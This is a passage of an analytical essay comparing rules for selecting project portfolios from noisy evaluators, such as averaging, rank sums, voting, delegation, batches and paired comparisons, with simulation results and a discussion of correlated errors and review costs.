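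These percentages look too low for β = 0. A project needs an average of about 4.3 to make the top ten, and the best project is worth about 4.9. Even if the best project is of type 10, where the average has an error of 2.9, its average exceeds 4.3 in 58% of cases, and more often for easier types. Over all types, averaging should include the best project about 69% of the time, and the rank sum does so about equally often. Averaging's rate would be about 57% at β = 2.5, so the published figures may be for a wider knowledge breadth.

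At β = 0, the rank sum's advantage seems to come from keeping poor projects out. A worthless type 10 project gets into the portfolio about 7% of the time under averaging and 4% under the rank sum.

### Budgets and choice sets where averaging wins

Böttcher and Klingebiel compared the two rules over many combinations of budget and choice set. At β = 0, averaging selects the better portfolio when the organisation picks one project from fewer than about ten, and when the budget covers much of the choice set.

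The budget determines whether an average needs correcting. If the organisation can fund half of its projects, the funding line is close to zero, the middle of the range. Shrinkage pulls every average towards zero but never moves one across it, so it leaves the selection almost unchanged. At β = 0, therefore, no rule does much better than averaging, even though some projects are much harder to judge than others.

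When the budget covers 30 projects, the funding cutoff is an average score of about 2. A project with that average could easily be better or worse than its score, so there is still little to correct. When the budget covers 10 projects, the cutoff is above 4. True quality can't be much higher than that but can be far lower, so a noisy average of 4.3 is probably too high. The rank sum's pull towards the middle helps in this case.

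Qualities and errors are symmetric around zero in this model, so finding the worst ten projects is the mirror image of finding the best ten. All 100 projects together are worth zero on average, so the value of funding 90 comes entirely from leaving out the worst ten. Each rule must therefore produce the same average portfolio value with a budget for 90 projects as with a budget for ten, and the rank sum should regain its lead of about 1 unit. Averaging's advantage must lie around the middle of the range of budgets rather than extend all the way up to m = n.

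The choice of rule matters less per funded project as the number of funded projects grows. With 100 candidates, two portfolios of ten may have no project in common, while two portfolios of 90 must share at least 80. If the budget covers all 100, every rule selects the same portfolio.

A short list favours averaging for a different reason. With two candidates, a ranking records only which one an evaluator prefers, so summing ranks amounts to a majority vote. There is also no middle rank, so ranking can't pull a poorly understood project towards the middle. At β = 0, all three evaluators are equally good at telling the two projects apart, and averaging makes better use of their estimates.

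The result can reverse when some evaluators know more than others. Here are the chances of choosing the better of two projects, worth 4.5 and 1:

| Evaluators' noise on both projects | Averaging | Rank sum | Approval voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 96% | 93% | 82% |
| 5, 0, 5 | 85% | 90% | 68% |

The second row describes two type 5 projects at β = 5. The central evaluator always ranks them correctly and needs only one of the others to agree. Each of the others is right 69% of the time, so at least one agrees in 90% of cases. Böttcher and Klingebiel find that at β = 5 the rank sum performs best even with only two candidates, and their results for β = 2.5 are similar.

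The rules finished in the same order with a budget for one or three projects as with a budget for ten. Böttcher and Klingebiel tested the smaller budgets in a separate set of 400,000 cases, in which the organisation had a shortlist of 30 projects.

### Projects outside everyone's expertise

A change in the market can leave a whole committee judging projects it knows little about. Polaroid's managers, for instance, knew analogue photography well when digital cameras arrived. Böttcher and Klingebiel represent such a change by shifting the project types while leaving the evaluators unchanged.

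In the milder case, types range from 5 to 15. With all the evaluators at position 5, the standard deviation of their errors ranges from 0 to 10, so its maximum is twice what it was before. In the more severe case, types range from 15 to 25, so every project is at least 10 away from an evaluator at position 5, and the standard deviation ranges from 10 to 20. The difference between the best and worst possible projects is still only 10.

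All the rules do worse, but the rank sum loses less than the others. At β = 0 in the severe case, averaging produces a portfolio worth only about 15, a third of the maximum. Perfect delegation overtakes the rank sum at a breadth of about 2 in the original setting, but only at about 5 when types run from 5 to 15.

Ge and colleagues found something similar in their model when they made every error four times as large. With three groups of evaluators and equal costs, every method lost value, but the Borda count lost the least. When the groups' expertise was widely spread, Borda did slightly better than many other methods.

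Every rule, including the rank sum despite its resilience, selects many weak projects when the evaluation errors are much larger than the differences in quality. The organisation may then gain more from finding a better-informed evaluator than from changing the rule.

### Other distributions of quality

Böttcher and Klingebiel also changed how many good projects there are. Besides the truncated normal distribution, they tried a power law over the same range from −5 to 5:

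| Distribution of quality | Maximum for 10 projects | Maximum for 30 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 44.6 | 104.0 |
| Truncated normal | 17.3 | 34.5 |
| Power law | 39.5 | 67.5 |

They report differences between the rules consistent with their main findings, except that voting compares better with averaging under the normal distribution. This is partly because the funding line is closer to zero and partly because averaging does much worse. With a normal distribution, β = 0 and a budget for ten projects, both rules produce portfolios worth about 8. As a share of the maximum, voting falls from 64% under the uniform distribution to about 46%, and averaging falls from 84% to about 45%.

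Under the normal distribution, the errors in unfamiliar fields are far larger than most of the real differences between projects. A project needs an average score above about 2.3 to be in the top ten. Only 1% of type 5 projects reach that level, because few projects are that good and the evaluators judge this type without error. Among type 10 projects, 22% reach it, mostly by luck. Voting favors type 5 projects instead. Half of them get three votes, compared with 13% of type 10 projects, because errors rarely push all three evaluations above zero at once. Voting therefore fills the portfolio with familiar, profitable projects, though not necessarily the best ones.

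Under the power law, good projects are scarce. About 70% have negative quality, and only about 5% have a quality above 4. Among 100 projects, the tenth-best has a quality of about 3 and the thirtieth-best about zero, so with a budget for 30, the funding cutoff is close to the threshold that voters already use.

### When projects cost different amounts

When costs vary, the most valuable projects may not make the best portfolio. Ge and colleagues therefore have each group rank projects by value per unit of cost. They add up each project's Borda points, multiply that total by the project's cost, and choose the affordable set with the highest sum.

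Multiplying by cost makes sense when the score is an actual estimate of value per unit of cost, because the result is the project's estimated value. It makes much less sense for points, as their own example shows. There are three projects and a budget of 1. Nobody makes any errors, so one evaluator's points are enough to show the result:

| Project | Value | Cost | Value per unit of cost | Points | Points × cost |
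|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is to fund projects 1 and 3, which together cost exactly 1 and are worth 11. The method instead funds project 2, which is worth only 2. It multiplies each project's points by its cost, which gives 1 for project 2 and 0.2 + 0 for projects 1 and 3. Project 1 offers 50 times as much value per unit of cost as project 2 but has only twice as many points, which is too few to offset its low cost in the multiplication.

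The same ranking produces the best possible portfolio if the organisation goes down it and funds each project it can still afford. It would fund project 1, skip project 2 because only 0.9 remained, and then fund project 3. This method can fail on other lists, but the example is an argument against treating points as amounts, not against ranking projects.

In Ge and colleagues' simulations, the loss is much smaller. They use 30 projects worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 30, with a budget of 15. In one version every project costs 1, so the budget covers the best 15, worth 345. In the other, costs fall from about 1.94 for the worst project to 0.06 for the best, so the budget covers the best 21, worth 420.

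With three groups and unequal costs, the Borda count achieves between 404 and 417, depending on the spread of expertise. That is at least 96% of the maximum, but most of the other methods do better. When the errors are four times as large and expertise is widely spread, the Borda count beats the mean, because its protection against wild estimates then matters more than the distortion from multiplying points by cost.

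Ge and colleagues report that the Borda count does better than the mean when costs are equal, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as weak when expertise is widely spread. Ranks can help little in this setting. The organisation funds exactly half the projects, so at β = 0 it has almost no reason to correct the averages, and the errors are small relative to values that run from 1 to 30. *Efficient Portfolio Selection through Preference Aggregation with Quicksort and the Bradley–Terry Model* (Ge, Böttcher and colleagues, 2025) keeps the equal-cost version and uses the mean and the Borda count as baselines.

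Two other methods do badly in the knapsack model for reasons that have little to do with the evaluators' judgement. Yes-or-no voting achieves only 245 to 269 out of 345 with equal costs, while picking 15 projects at random would yield 232.5. Groups approve any project they value above zero, but every project is worth at least 1, so they approve nearly everything. The z-score method gives about half the projects negative scores, and the algorithm that fills the knapsack leaves those projects out even when the budget could cover them. An organisation that funded the m highest z-scores would not have this problem.

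### How much depends on unequal noise

In Böttcher and Klingebiel's model, noise varies only between projects when β = 0, and the rank sum helps by putting unfamiliar projects at a disadvantage. When β = 5, noise also varies greatly between evaluators judging the same project, and the rank sum helps by limiting the influence of badly informed evaluators.

If the noise is the same for every evaluator and project, both advantages disappear and no rule can beat the mean, though the rank sum comes close. With 100 projects, a budget for ten and σ = 2.5 throughout, averaging selects a portfolio worth about 39, and the rank sum selects one worth about half a unit less. In the original model at β = 0, by contrast, the rank sum's portfolio is worth about one unit more than the one averaging selects.

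Simulations that test this directly are hard to find. Procaccia and colleagues hold accuracy equal across alternatives, but they compare the Borda count only with other methods that use rankings or approvals (such as the Kemeny rule, plurality voting and k-approval), not with averaging.

In *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, Hastie and Kameda simulate nine rules, including averaging. Majority and plurality rules performed about as well as averaging, which requires more effort from the group. According to *long live the majority*, Cognition and Culture's description of the study, the simulated agents had ten options to judge and the rules also included the Borda count. However, the plurality rule picks only the option with the most support. Its success at that task is little evidence of how well it would choose ten projects from 100, where the organisation also needs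 to know how the second-best project compares with the eleventh.

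## How the number of evaluators changes the answer

Summing ranks selects the better portfolio when there are about ten evaluators or fewer, and averaging scores selects the better one when there are more. Böttcher and Klingebiel found this reversal when they enlarged the committee, and it holds even when the evaluators' expertise varies widely. At β = 0, averaging leads by 2.57% with 100 evaluators, 2.86% with 200, 3.06% with 500 and 3.12% with 1,000.

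They also found that approval voting at β = 0 gains very little, even from ten times as many evaluators. The model's formulas and the published gaps give these approximate portfolio values at β = 0, with a budget for ten projects:

| Evaluators | Approval voting | Rank sum | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 33 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| 100 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| No limit | 33 | 43 | 44.6 |

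When evaluators vote on whether each project is profitable, having more than about ten of them does not improve the selected portfolio. Two evaluators who report numbers would select a portfolio worth about 35, which is more than any number of voters could achieve.

### What each total approaches

As a panel grows, the evaluators' errors cancel out. A project's average score approaches its true quality, its average rank approaches the rank expected from a single evaluator, and its vote share approaches Φ(q/σ). The last two limits still depend on the noise.

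Research on elections and paired comparisons finds the same limit for the rank sum. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that an option's share of wins approaches its average chance of beating a rival. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) shows that the option with the highest expected score wins in a very large election, and bounds how far that option can fall short of the best one.

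Take two projects judged by evaluators at position 5. Project A is of type 5 and worth 3.5, so they judge it without error. Project B is of type 10 and worth 4.5, and their errors about it have a standard deviation of 5. Each rule has the following chance of putting B, the better project, ahead:

| Rule | Three evaluators | Unlimited evaluators | Expected contribution per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
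| Averaging | 64% | 100% | A 3.5, B 4.5 |
| Rank sum | 43% | 0% in a typical pool | A 79 points, B 75 points |
| Approval voting | 27% | 0% | A 1 vote, B 0.82 votes |

With three evaluators, B can still win under any rule if the errors happen to favour it. Chance errors matter less with a larger panel, so the rank sum and voting become more likely to produce the wrong choice.

The same thing happens across the whole portfolio. With unlimited rankings and a budget for ten, a type 5 project typically needs to be worth about 3.4 to get funded, while a type 8 project needs about 4.1. A type 10 project does not get funded even if it is worth 5, the maximum.

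The rank sum does well in small committees because this handicap is useful there. At β = 0 it treats a good type 10 project roughly like a type 5 project worth 0.65 times as much, whatever the number of evaluators. Proper shrinkage would multiply the project's average by 0.5 with three evaluators, 0.77 with ten and 0.97 with 100, while plain averaging in effect multiplies it by 1. The rank sum's 0.65 is much closer than 1 to the right figure with three evaluators, somewhat closer with ten and much further from it with 100. Ranks also discard some information about distances, which helps to explain why averaging has caught up by ten evaluators.

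Projects at the edges of the range still lose points to noise when many evaluators are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The evaluators' errors have an average standard deviation of 5 on a type 10 project, compared with 2.5 on a type 5 project.

### Does the comparison with the median explain the reversal?

Böttcher and Klingebiel explain the reversal with their analogy to the mean and the median. The median resists outliers in small samples, but the mean is more precise when errors are normal.

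The analogy fits small committees with mixed expertise, where one badly informed evaluator can badly distort an average, but it fits large committees poorly. In a large panel with equal normal errors, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's, but both approach the true quality as the panel grows. Selecting by medians at β = 0 would therefore trail averaging by only about 0.5% with 100 evaluators and 0.05% with 1,000. The rank sum trails averaging by much more, and its deficit grows with the number of evaluators.

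When evaluators are widely spread, the analogy between the rank sum and the median even predicts the wrong winner. Suppose 45 evaluators are spaced evenly between 0 and 10. A few of them know any given project very well, so their estimates cluster near the truth and keep the median there, while the distant evaluators' errors shift the mean. The median's error is about half as large as the mean's. If the rank sum behaved like a median, it should therefore beat averaging in this setting, but averaging does better.

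The analogy fails because more evaluators make the median more accurate but leave the rank sum's handicap on unfamiliar projects in place.

### Errors that evaluators share

Averaging approaches the truth only if the evaluators' errors are independent. If their errors about a project correlate at ρ, the variance of the mean approaches ρσ² as the panel grows, instead of zero. N such evaluators are worth

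N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and their analysis found that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly.

Here is what averaging achieves at β = 0, with a budget for ten, if the evaluators share some of their errors:

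| Evaluators | Independent errors | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.5 | 36.5 | 34.5 |
| 10 | 41.5 | 40 | 37 |
| 25 | 43 | 41 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 44 | 41.5 | 38 |
| No limit | 44.6 | 41.5 | 38 |

At ρ = 0.3, an unlimited number of evaluators do about as well as three or four independent ones. Going from three to ten of these correlated evaluators still adds about 2.5 units, but going from ten to 100 adds only about one.

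Shared error could also raise the panel size at which averages overtake the rank sum. At ρ = 0.3, even a huge panel's averages need about as much shrinkage as those of three or four independent evaluators. The rank sum is ahead at that size, so with shared error it might stay ahead however large the panel is. Böttcher and Klingebiel did not simulate this case.

More evaluators can also make a panel look better informed than it is. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates lasting biases, which evaluators may share, from errors that vary by occasion. If the biases of twelve evaluators correlate at 0.9, averaging removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. It also cuts their occasional errors to 29% of one person's, so the panel's scores become much steadier without becoming much less biased. (A bias that raises every project's score equally is harmless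 here, because it leaves the order unchanged. A shared enthusiasm for one fashionable field is not.)

Agreement between evaluators does not show that they are right, because they may share an error. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. The reviewers agreed most about the investigator. The paper suggests that they may have counted past grants and publications, which would produce agreement whether or not those counts predict good research.

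When the right answers are known, researchers can directly measure how much evaluators' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models on about 1,000 labelled items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

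### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for large groups is Condorcet's jury theorem. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, one of which is right, and that each votes for the answer they believe in. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101.

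At β = 0, the evaluators in Böttcher and Klingebiel's model meet these conditions when they vote on whether a project is profitable. The probability of a correct vote varies by project but is always above one half. A large enough crowd would identify every profitable project, but approval voting would still select a portfolio worth only 33, because about 50 projects are profitable and the budget covers ten.

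The theorem also applies to comparisons between two projects, because each evaluator is more likely than not to rank the better one higher, however unequal the noise. In the earlier example, 58% of evaluators would rank B above A. A majority vote on the pair would be right 62% of the time with three evaluators and about 95% of the time with 101. A still gets the higher rank sum in the long run, because it beats weak projects more reliably than B does and so gets more points from them. A method that uses only the majority result for each pair would recover the true order from the same rankings with enough evaluators. Copeland's rule, for example, orders projects by how many rivals each one beats by a majority.

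These results depend on voters making independent errors. Suppose each voter is usually right 70% of the time, but in one case out of five a misleading market report lowers everyone's accuracy to 30%. Each voter is then right 62% of the time overall, so if errors were independent, the majority in a very large group would almost never be wrong. Here the majority is almost always wrong when the report is misleading, and its overall accuracy can't rise above 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result and calculates that with a correlation of 0.1 between votes, the vote share of 1,000 people varies about as much as that of ten independent voters.

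The amount of correlation a group can tolerate depends on its structure. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), which studies voters who may follow an opinion leader, points out that correlations can differ from pair to pair. When they do, no single correlation threshold for the whole group can guarantee that the theorem holds.

### What another evaluator costs

Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at two British research councils. Reviewers reported a median of five hours per review. At that rate, adding one evaluator to each of 100 proposals would take 500 hours, or about 30% of the 1,650-hour working year that the study assumes. A short internal pitch would take less time to review than a full grant application.

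If each review takes five hours and evaluators' errors are independent, going from three evaluators to ten takes 3,500 more hours and raises the value of the portfolio chosen by averaging by about 4 units. Going from ten to 25 takes another 7,500 hours and adds about 1.5 units, and going from 25 to 100 takes another 37,500 hours and adds about 1. A fourth evaluator would add about 1.4 units to a committee of three that averages its scores. If the three evaluators used the rank sum instead, they would add about 1 unit without more reviews, though ranking the proposals might take longer than scoring them.

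Real reviewers may be much noisier than the model's evaluators, which would make extra reviews more valuable. Forscher and colleagues estimate that with three reviewers, only 20% of the variance in average scores reflects consistent differences between proposals, and that raising this to 50% would take 12 reviewers. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's model at β = 0, a single evaluator reaches 50% across the whole pool. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, because all 48 proposals eventually won funding, perhaps after revision, and similar proposals are harder to tell apart. Still, if evaluators are this noisy, the reversal may well need more than ten of them.

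Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, recommends five reviewers. The study used 100 applications for Canadian postdoctoral fellowships, each with nine independent scores. Snell repeatedly drew scores from each set of nine to simulate panels of different sizes, and checked how often one more reviewer changed the funding decisions. The benefit of adding reviewers levelled off at around five. This does not show that five reviewers are enough to find the best applicants, because the study measured how stable the decisions were, and one more score hardly changes an average of 20 scores even if they are all pure noise.

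Organisations may struggle to recruit even 25 evaluators. Böttcher and Klingebiel suggest 25 as an upper bound, citing an IBM programme called iFundIT in which 25 colleagues reviewed projects. IBM gave each of 359 registered employees $2,000 of company money to spend on colleagues' ideas. The original study, *Idea Assessment via Enterprise Crowdfunding* (Feldmann, Gimpel and colleagues, 2014), reports 25 as the minimum number of people who viewed each of the 55 proposals. But viewing a proposal is much less than evaluating it. On average, only about nine people put money into each idea, and IBM did not ask the others to score or rank it.

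The employees also decided quickly. In 68% of cases, they backed an idea the first time they opened its description. The model holds each person's accuracy constant as the group grows, but people in a large group may each give a proposal less attention. If hurried reading doubles the standard deviation of everyone's errors, 25 evaluators together are only about as accurate as six careful ones.

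## Dividing the work: experts, batches and paired comparisons

If evaluators cannot all read every project, an organisation can divide the projects among them. Under delegation, only the evaluator whose expertise best fits a project judges it, and the organisation funds the m projects with the highest estimates. With 100 projects and three evaluators, this takes 100 evaluations instead of 300.

### Delegating each project to an expert

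Delegation helps only if the evaluators know different things. When knowledge breadth (β) is 0, delegating is the same as relying on one person, and with a budget for ten projects the portfolio is worth about 29. Delegation overtakes the rank sum when β reaches about 2, and Böttcher and Klingebiel find that it does best at about 3.3.

The best positions have a simple formula. If project types run evenly from t_low to t_high, evaluator j of N should stand at

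t_low + (2j − 1)(t_high − t_low)/(2N).

This divides the line into N equal segments and puts one evaluator in the middle of each. Three evaluators on a line from 0 to 10 belong at 5/3, 5 and 25/3, which corresponds to β = 10/3. No project is then more than 5/3 from its expert, and the average distance is 5/6, a third of the distance at β = 0. Under the model's formulas, the portfolio is worth about 41.5, close to the ceiling of 44.6. At β = 5 the outer evaluators are at the ends of the line, so half of the range they know best contains no projects, and the value falls to about 39.

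A large group can match three well-placed experts without anyone having to identify the experts. Böttcher and Klingebiel find that this takes about 13 evaluators under the rank sum and about 15 under averaging. A simple calculation supports the second figure. At β = 10/3, the mean of 15 estimates has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.92, close to the single expert's 0.96. But if 15 people each read 100 projects, they make 1,500 evaluations, fifteen times as many as delegation needs.

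They report that voting needs 45 or more evaluators to compete with delegation at every knowledge breadth. For a budget of ten, even that seems too favorable to voting, because at β = 10/3 the vote shares of an unlimited panel would select a portfolio worth only about 40.

### When projects reach the wrong expert

Delegation requires someone to know in advance which evaluator suits each project. Böttcher and Klingebiel model mistaken assignments with an error parameter r, which they take from Csaszar and Eggers. With three evaluators, a project reaches the best-suited one with probability 1 − 2r/3 and each of the others with probability r/3. Assignments are always right at r = 0 and random at r = 1.

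With a small budget, delegation no longer clearly outperforms the rank sum once r reaches about 0.2, even though 87% of projects still go to the right expert. Errors matter less with a larger budget.

It may seem odd that so few mistakes do so much damage. The model's formulas suggest why. At β = 10/3 and r = 0.2, the ten funded projects are worth about 36, down from 41.5, and they come disproportionately from the wrong assignments:

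| Project went to | Share of the pool | Share of the funded projects | Average quality if funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right expert | 87% | 72% | 4.2 |
| Someone else | 13% | 28% | 2.1 |

An ill-suited evaluator makes large errors and greatly overrates some projects, which the organisation may then fund because it chooses the projects with the highest estimates. With only one estimate per project, no other evaluator's judgement offsets the error. The organisation could limit the damage by getting a second opinion on the 20 or so projects with the highest estimates, which would add about 20 evaluations rather than 200.

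Conferences that assign papers to reviewers by algorithm face this matching problem on a large scale. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023) tested several matching algorithms against researchers' ratings of their own expertise on papers they had already read for their work, and found that the algorithms made "a large number of errors". Matching innovation projects may be even harder, because a new kind of project may have no obvious expert.

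On the other hand, the parameter r probably exaggerates the harm of a typical mistake, since it assumes that a misdirected project goes to the worst-placed evaluator as often as to the second-best. For a type 3.4 project, it hardly matters whether the evaluator is at 5/3 or 5, because their errors have standard deviations of about 1.7 and 1.6. Many real matching errors may also be between evaluators who are almost equally suitable. *MERIT* (2026), which presents a newer matching method (unrelated to the lottery algorithm of the same name), examines 88 pairs that the method ordered correctly and its strongest competitor did not. The two expertise ratings differed by a single step in 72% of them and by two or three steps, where a mistake does more harm, in the other 28%.

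### Batches

An organisation with many evaluators can instead give each of them a batch. Böttcher and Klingebiel test 30 evaluators who each judge ten of the 100 projects, so that every project still gets three evaluations. The total stays at 300 evaluations, but each person does ten instead of 100. They chose ten as a cautious guess at how many projects a person can compare reliably. In the experiments they cite, some people ranked about 30 sports teams without apparent difficulty, while others struggled to rank eight Kickstarter projects.

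Averaging improves relative to the rank sum under this arrangement, at least when knowledge breadth is low. This is partly because ties are frequent, but even without them, a rank within a batch would be weaker evidence than a rank on the full list, because it only compares the project with nine others. A random batch has a 33% chance of containing none of the ten best projects and a 26% chance of containing at least two. The evaluator ranks some project first in either case, whereas numerical estimates also reflect how strong the batch is.

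The effect is clearest when evaluators make no errors. In the earlier example with ten panels, the rank sum puts every batch winner ahead of every runner-up, so an organisation with money for ten projects funds the ten winners. The best of ten projects is worth 4.09 on average, so the portfolio is worth 40.9. Averaging the scores would instead select the ten best projects overall, whichever batches they are in.

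The organisation could also let each group of evaluators choose one project from its own batch. This local selection has the following effect when nobody makes errors:

| Rule | Central selection | Local selection |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Rank sum | 40.9 | 40.9 |

Averaging loses 3.7 units because the groups no longer compare their scores. The rank sum loses nothing because it already funded the batch winners under central selection. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulations, where evaluators do make errors, local selection is usually worse than central selection. The rank sum again loses the least, because the runner-up in one batch rarely has more points than the winner of another.

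The loss could be larger in a company that gives each department an equal share of the budget. In the model, good projects are equally likely in every field. If most of this year's good ideas come from one department, a company that funds one project per department will turn down several of them and fund weaker ones elsewhere.

Assigning batches by expertise works better than assigning them at random, especially when knowledge breadth is high. Böttcher and Klingebiel order the projects by type and the evaluators by expertise, then give the first ten projects to the first three evaluators, the next ten to the next three, and so on. At β = 5, an evaluator's expertise is on average about 3.4 away from the type of a randomly chosen project, but usually less than 1 away from the type of a matched one.

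Mixing the batches would also help the rank sum. A project is compared with only nine others if its three evaluators all have the same batch, but with up to 27 if each has a different one. It is then less likely to win or lose because of which projects it happened to be compared with. But no group of evaluators would share a batch from which it could choose a winner locally.

The ALMA radio observatory in Chile uses small batches to allocate telescope time. It once relied entirely on panels, in which relatively few scientists each read many proposals. According to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022), the main reason for the change was that reviewers can read more carefully when they each have fewer proposals. If so, small batches could improve accuracy as well as spread the work. Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulation leaves out this possible gain because it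 holds each evaluator's noise fixed.

### Asking for less than a full ranking

Another way to save effort is to ask each evaluator easier questions about the whole list. Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026), in *Query-Based Committee Selection*, study questions that ask a voter to sort a set of candidates into ordered groups of given sizes. "Which is your favourite?" is one such question, and "Which half do you prefer?" is another. They measure a question's difficulty by

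number of candidates × number of groups × (1 − variance of the group shares).

The last factor makes an even split cost more than picking a single favourite. With 64 projects, asking for a complete ranking at once means 64 groups of one and costs 64 × 64 = 4,096. Asking for the better half costs 64 × 2 = 128. Splitting both halves again costs another 128, and six such rounds produce the complete ranking for 768. An organisation could also stop after three rounds, which cost 384, when each evaluator has sorted the projects into eight ordered groups of eight.

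Zimet and colleagues simulated several kinds of election and tried to reproduce the committee that the rank sum would choose from complete rankings. Repeated splitting gave the best balance between effort and accuracy. The simulated voters always answered in line with their own rankings, and the goal was to recover the rank sum's choice, not to find the best candidates. The result therefore suggests how a funding committee could collect rankings with less effort, but the method would not improve the judgements behind them.

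### Paired comparisons with probabilities

The simplest comparison is between two projects. In their 2025 paper, Ge and colleagues ask how evaluators could build a portfolio from such comparisons if they also reported how sure they were. In the model, an evaluator who perceives projects i and j as worth x_i and x_j gives i the following probability of being better:

Φ((x_i − x_j)/√(σ_i² + σ_j²)),

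where σ_i and σ_j are that evaluator's own noise levels on the two projects. Suppose the estimates are 4 and 1. If both noise levels are 3, the evaluator is 76% sure that the first project is better. If both are 1, the figure is 98%.

The organisation averages these probabilities over the evaluators. If one evaluator gives project 1 an 80% chance of beating project 2 and another gives it 46%, the average is 63% and project 1 wins. A rank sum would give each project one win and so produce a tie. Extreme estimates also distort the result less than they would distort an ordinary mean, because no probability can exceed 1.

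Ge and colleagues turn the averages into a portfolio in two main ways. One is Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm. It picks one project as the pivot and compares every other project with it. Projects whose average probability of beating the pivot is above one half go into one group, and the rest go into another. The algorithm repeats this within each group until all the projects are ranked, and the organisation funds the top m.

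The other way is to fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each project a strength π and sets the probability that i beats j at π_i/(π_i + π_j). With two projects and an average probability of 63%, the first must be 0.63/0.37, or 1.7, times as strong as the second. With more projects, the strengths usually cannot match every probability exactly. The fitting procedure starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces each strength with

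Σ_j [w_ij π_j/(π_i + π_j)] / Σ_j [w_ji/(π_i + π_j)],

where w_ij is the average probability that i beats j. When the strengths stop changing, the wins that they predict for each project add up to its actual total of w_ij.

If the evaluators compare every pair, a project's predicted total rises with its strength. Because of this last property, the full Bradley–Terry method selects the projects with the highest summed probabilities. It is a rank sum in which a confident win counts for nearly one point and a doubtful win for little more than half a point. Any gain over the ordinary rank sum comes from these fractions, not from the model of strengths.

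The strengths are useful when some pairs are not compared. A version with fewer comparisons, called two-phase Bradley–Terry, places the projects in a random circle and compares each one only with its neighbours. It fits strengths to the results, rearranges the circle in order of strength, compares the new neighbours and fits the strengths again. The outcome can depend on which pairs are compared. In one example, a single evaluator puts three projects at 1, 3.5 and 4, with noise levels of 3, 0.1 and 3. Comparing the first with the second and the second with the third puts the third project on top. Comparing the first with each of the others puts the second on top, because the evaluator is surer that the second beats the first than that the third does.

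The main test reuses the equal-cost case from the knapsack paper, in which three evaluators choose 15 of 30 projects and the maximum is 345. These are the numbers of pairs that each method compares, and every evaluator has to judge each pair:

| Method | Pairs compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all pairs | 435 | Beats the mean and the rank sum, especially at high β |
| Quicksort | 265 at β = 0, 193 at β = 10 | Beats the mean and the rank sum, especially at high β |
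| Two-phase Bradley–Terry | about 58 | Worse than both when β is below about 5.5 |

Adding a second phase to Quicksort takes one more comparison. The second phase makes little difference when evaluators report exact probabilities, but it helps when they have to choose from a short list of values such as 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.99.

Ge and colleagues consider the first two methods too laborious for practical use and recommend two-phase Bradley–Terry. Their results make this recommendation hard to accept. At β = 5 the outer evaluators are already at the ends of the range of project types, so the recommended method beats the simpler rules only when some evaluators specialise in fields with no projects. An evaluator who estimated or ranked 30 projects would also do less work than one who judged 58 pairs.

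Quicksort could need fewer comparisons than the table shows. The simulated projects start in order of their true value, and the published algorithm takes the last project in each group as the pivot. On a nearly sorted list, this splits the groups very unevenly. Shuffling the list first would reduce the average to about 128 comparisons.

The more serious difficulty is that the comparison with averaging and the rank sum is uneven. The new methods use each evaluator's exact noise level on every project, which neither of the older rules receives. Their fairer rival is a mean with inverse-variance weights, which uses the same information. The difference shows in the earlier example of two type 5 projects, worth 4.5 and 1, with evaluators at 0, 5 and 10:

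| Method | Uses the noise levels | Chance of choosing the better project |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | No | 85% |
| Rank sum | No | 90% |
| Averaged win probabilities | Yes | 97% |
| Inverse-variance mean | Yes | 100% |

The central evaluator makes no error on these projects, so an inverse-variance mean relies on that evaluator alone. Averaging the probabilities gives everyone's answer equal weight, so the two outer evaluators can still outweigh the central one if both are confidently wrong. Ge and colleagues' 2025 test does not include an inverse-variance mean.

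Probabilities might still be more practical, because people may find it easier to say "I am only 55% sure" than to state the standard deviation of their error. But this helps only if evaluators know when their judgements are less reliable. If they were equally confident about familiar and unfamiliar projects, their probabilities would not show which judgements to trust.

### Short summaries first, full reviews later

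Delegation and batching give every project about the same amount of attention, including the many that have no chance of funding. Staged selection uses a quick first review to decide which projects get a more thorough second one. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulates such a procedure for the NeurIPS conference, which received 30,709 papers in 2026 and accepts about a quarter.

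Under the current system, about three reviewers read each paper in full and spend two hours each, or about six hours per paper. In the staged procedure, an automated check first rejects a fifth of the papers. People who submitted papers then sort summaries of about one page from best to worst in sets of ten, and each summary appears in 20 different sets. The 30% of papers with the best average positions get three full reviews each. The conference then accepts papers based on a combined ranking, in which the sorts count for 87%.

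If reading and placing a summary takes six minutes, the expert hours per paper are

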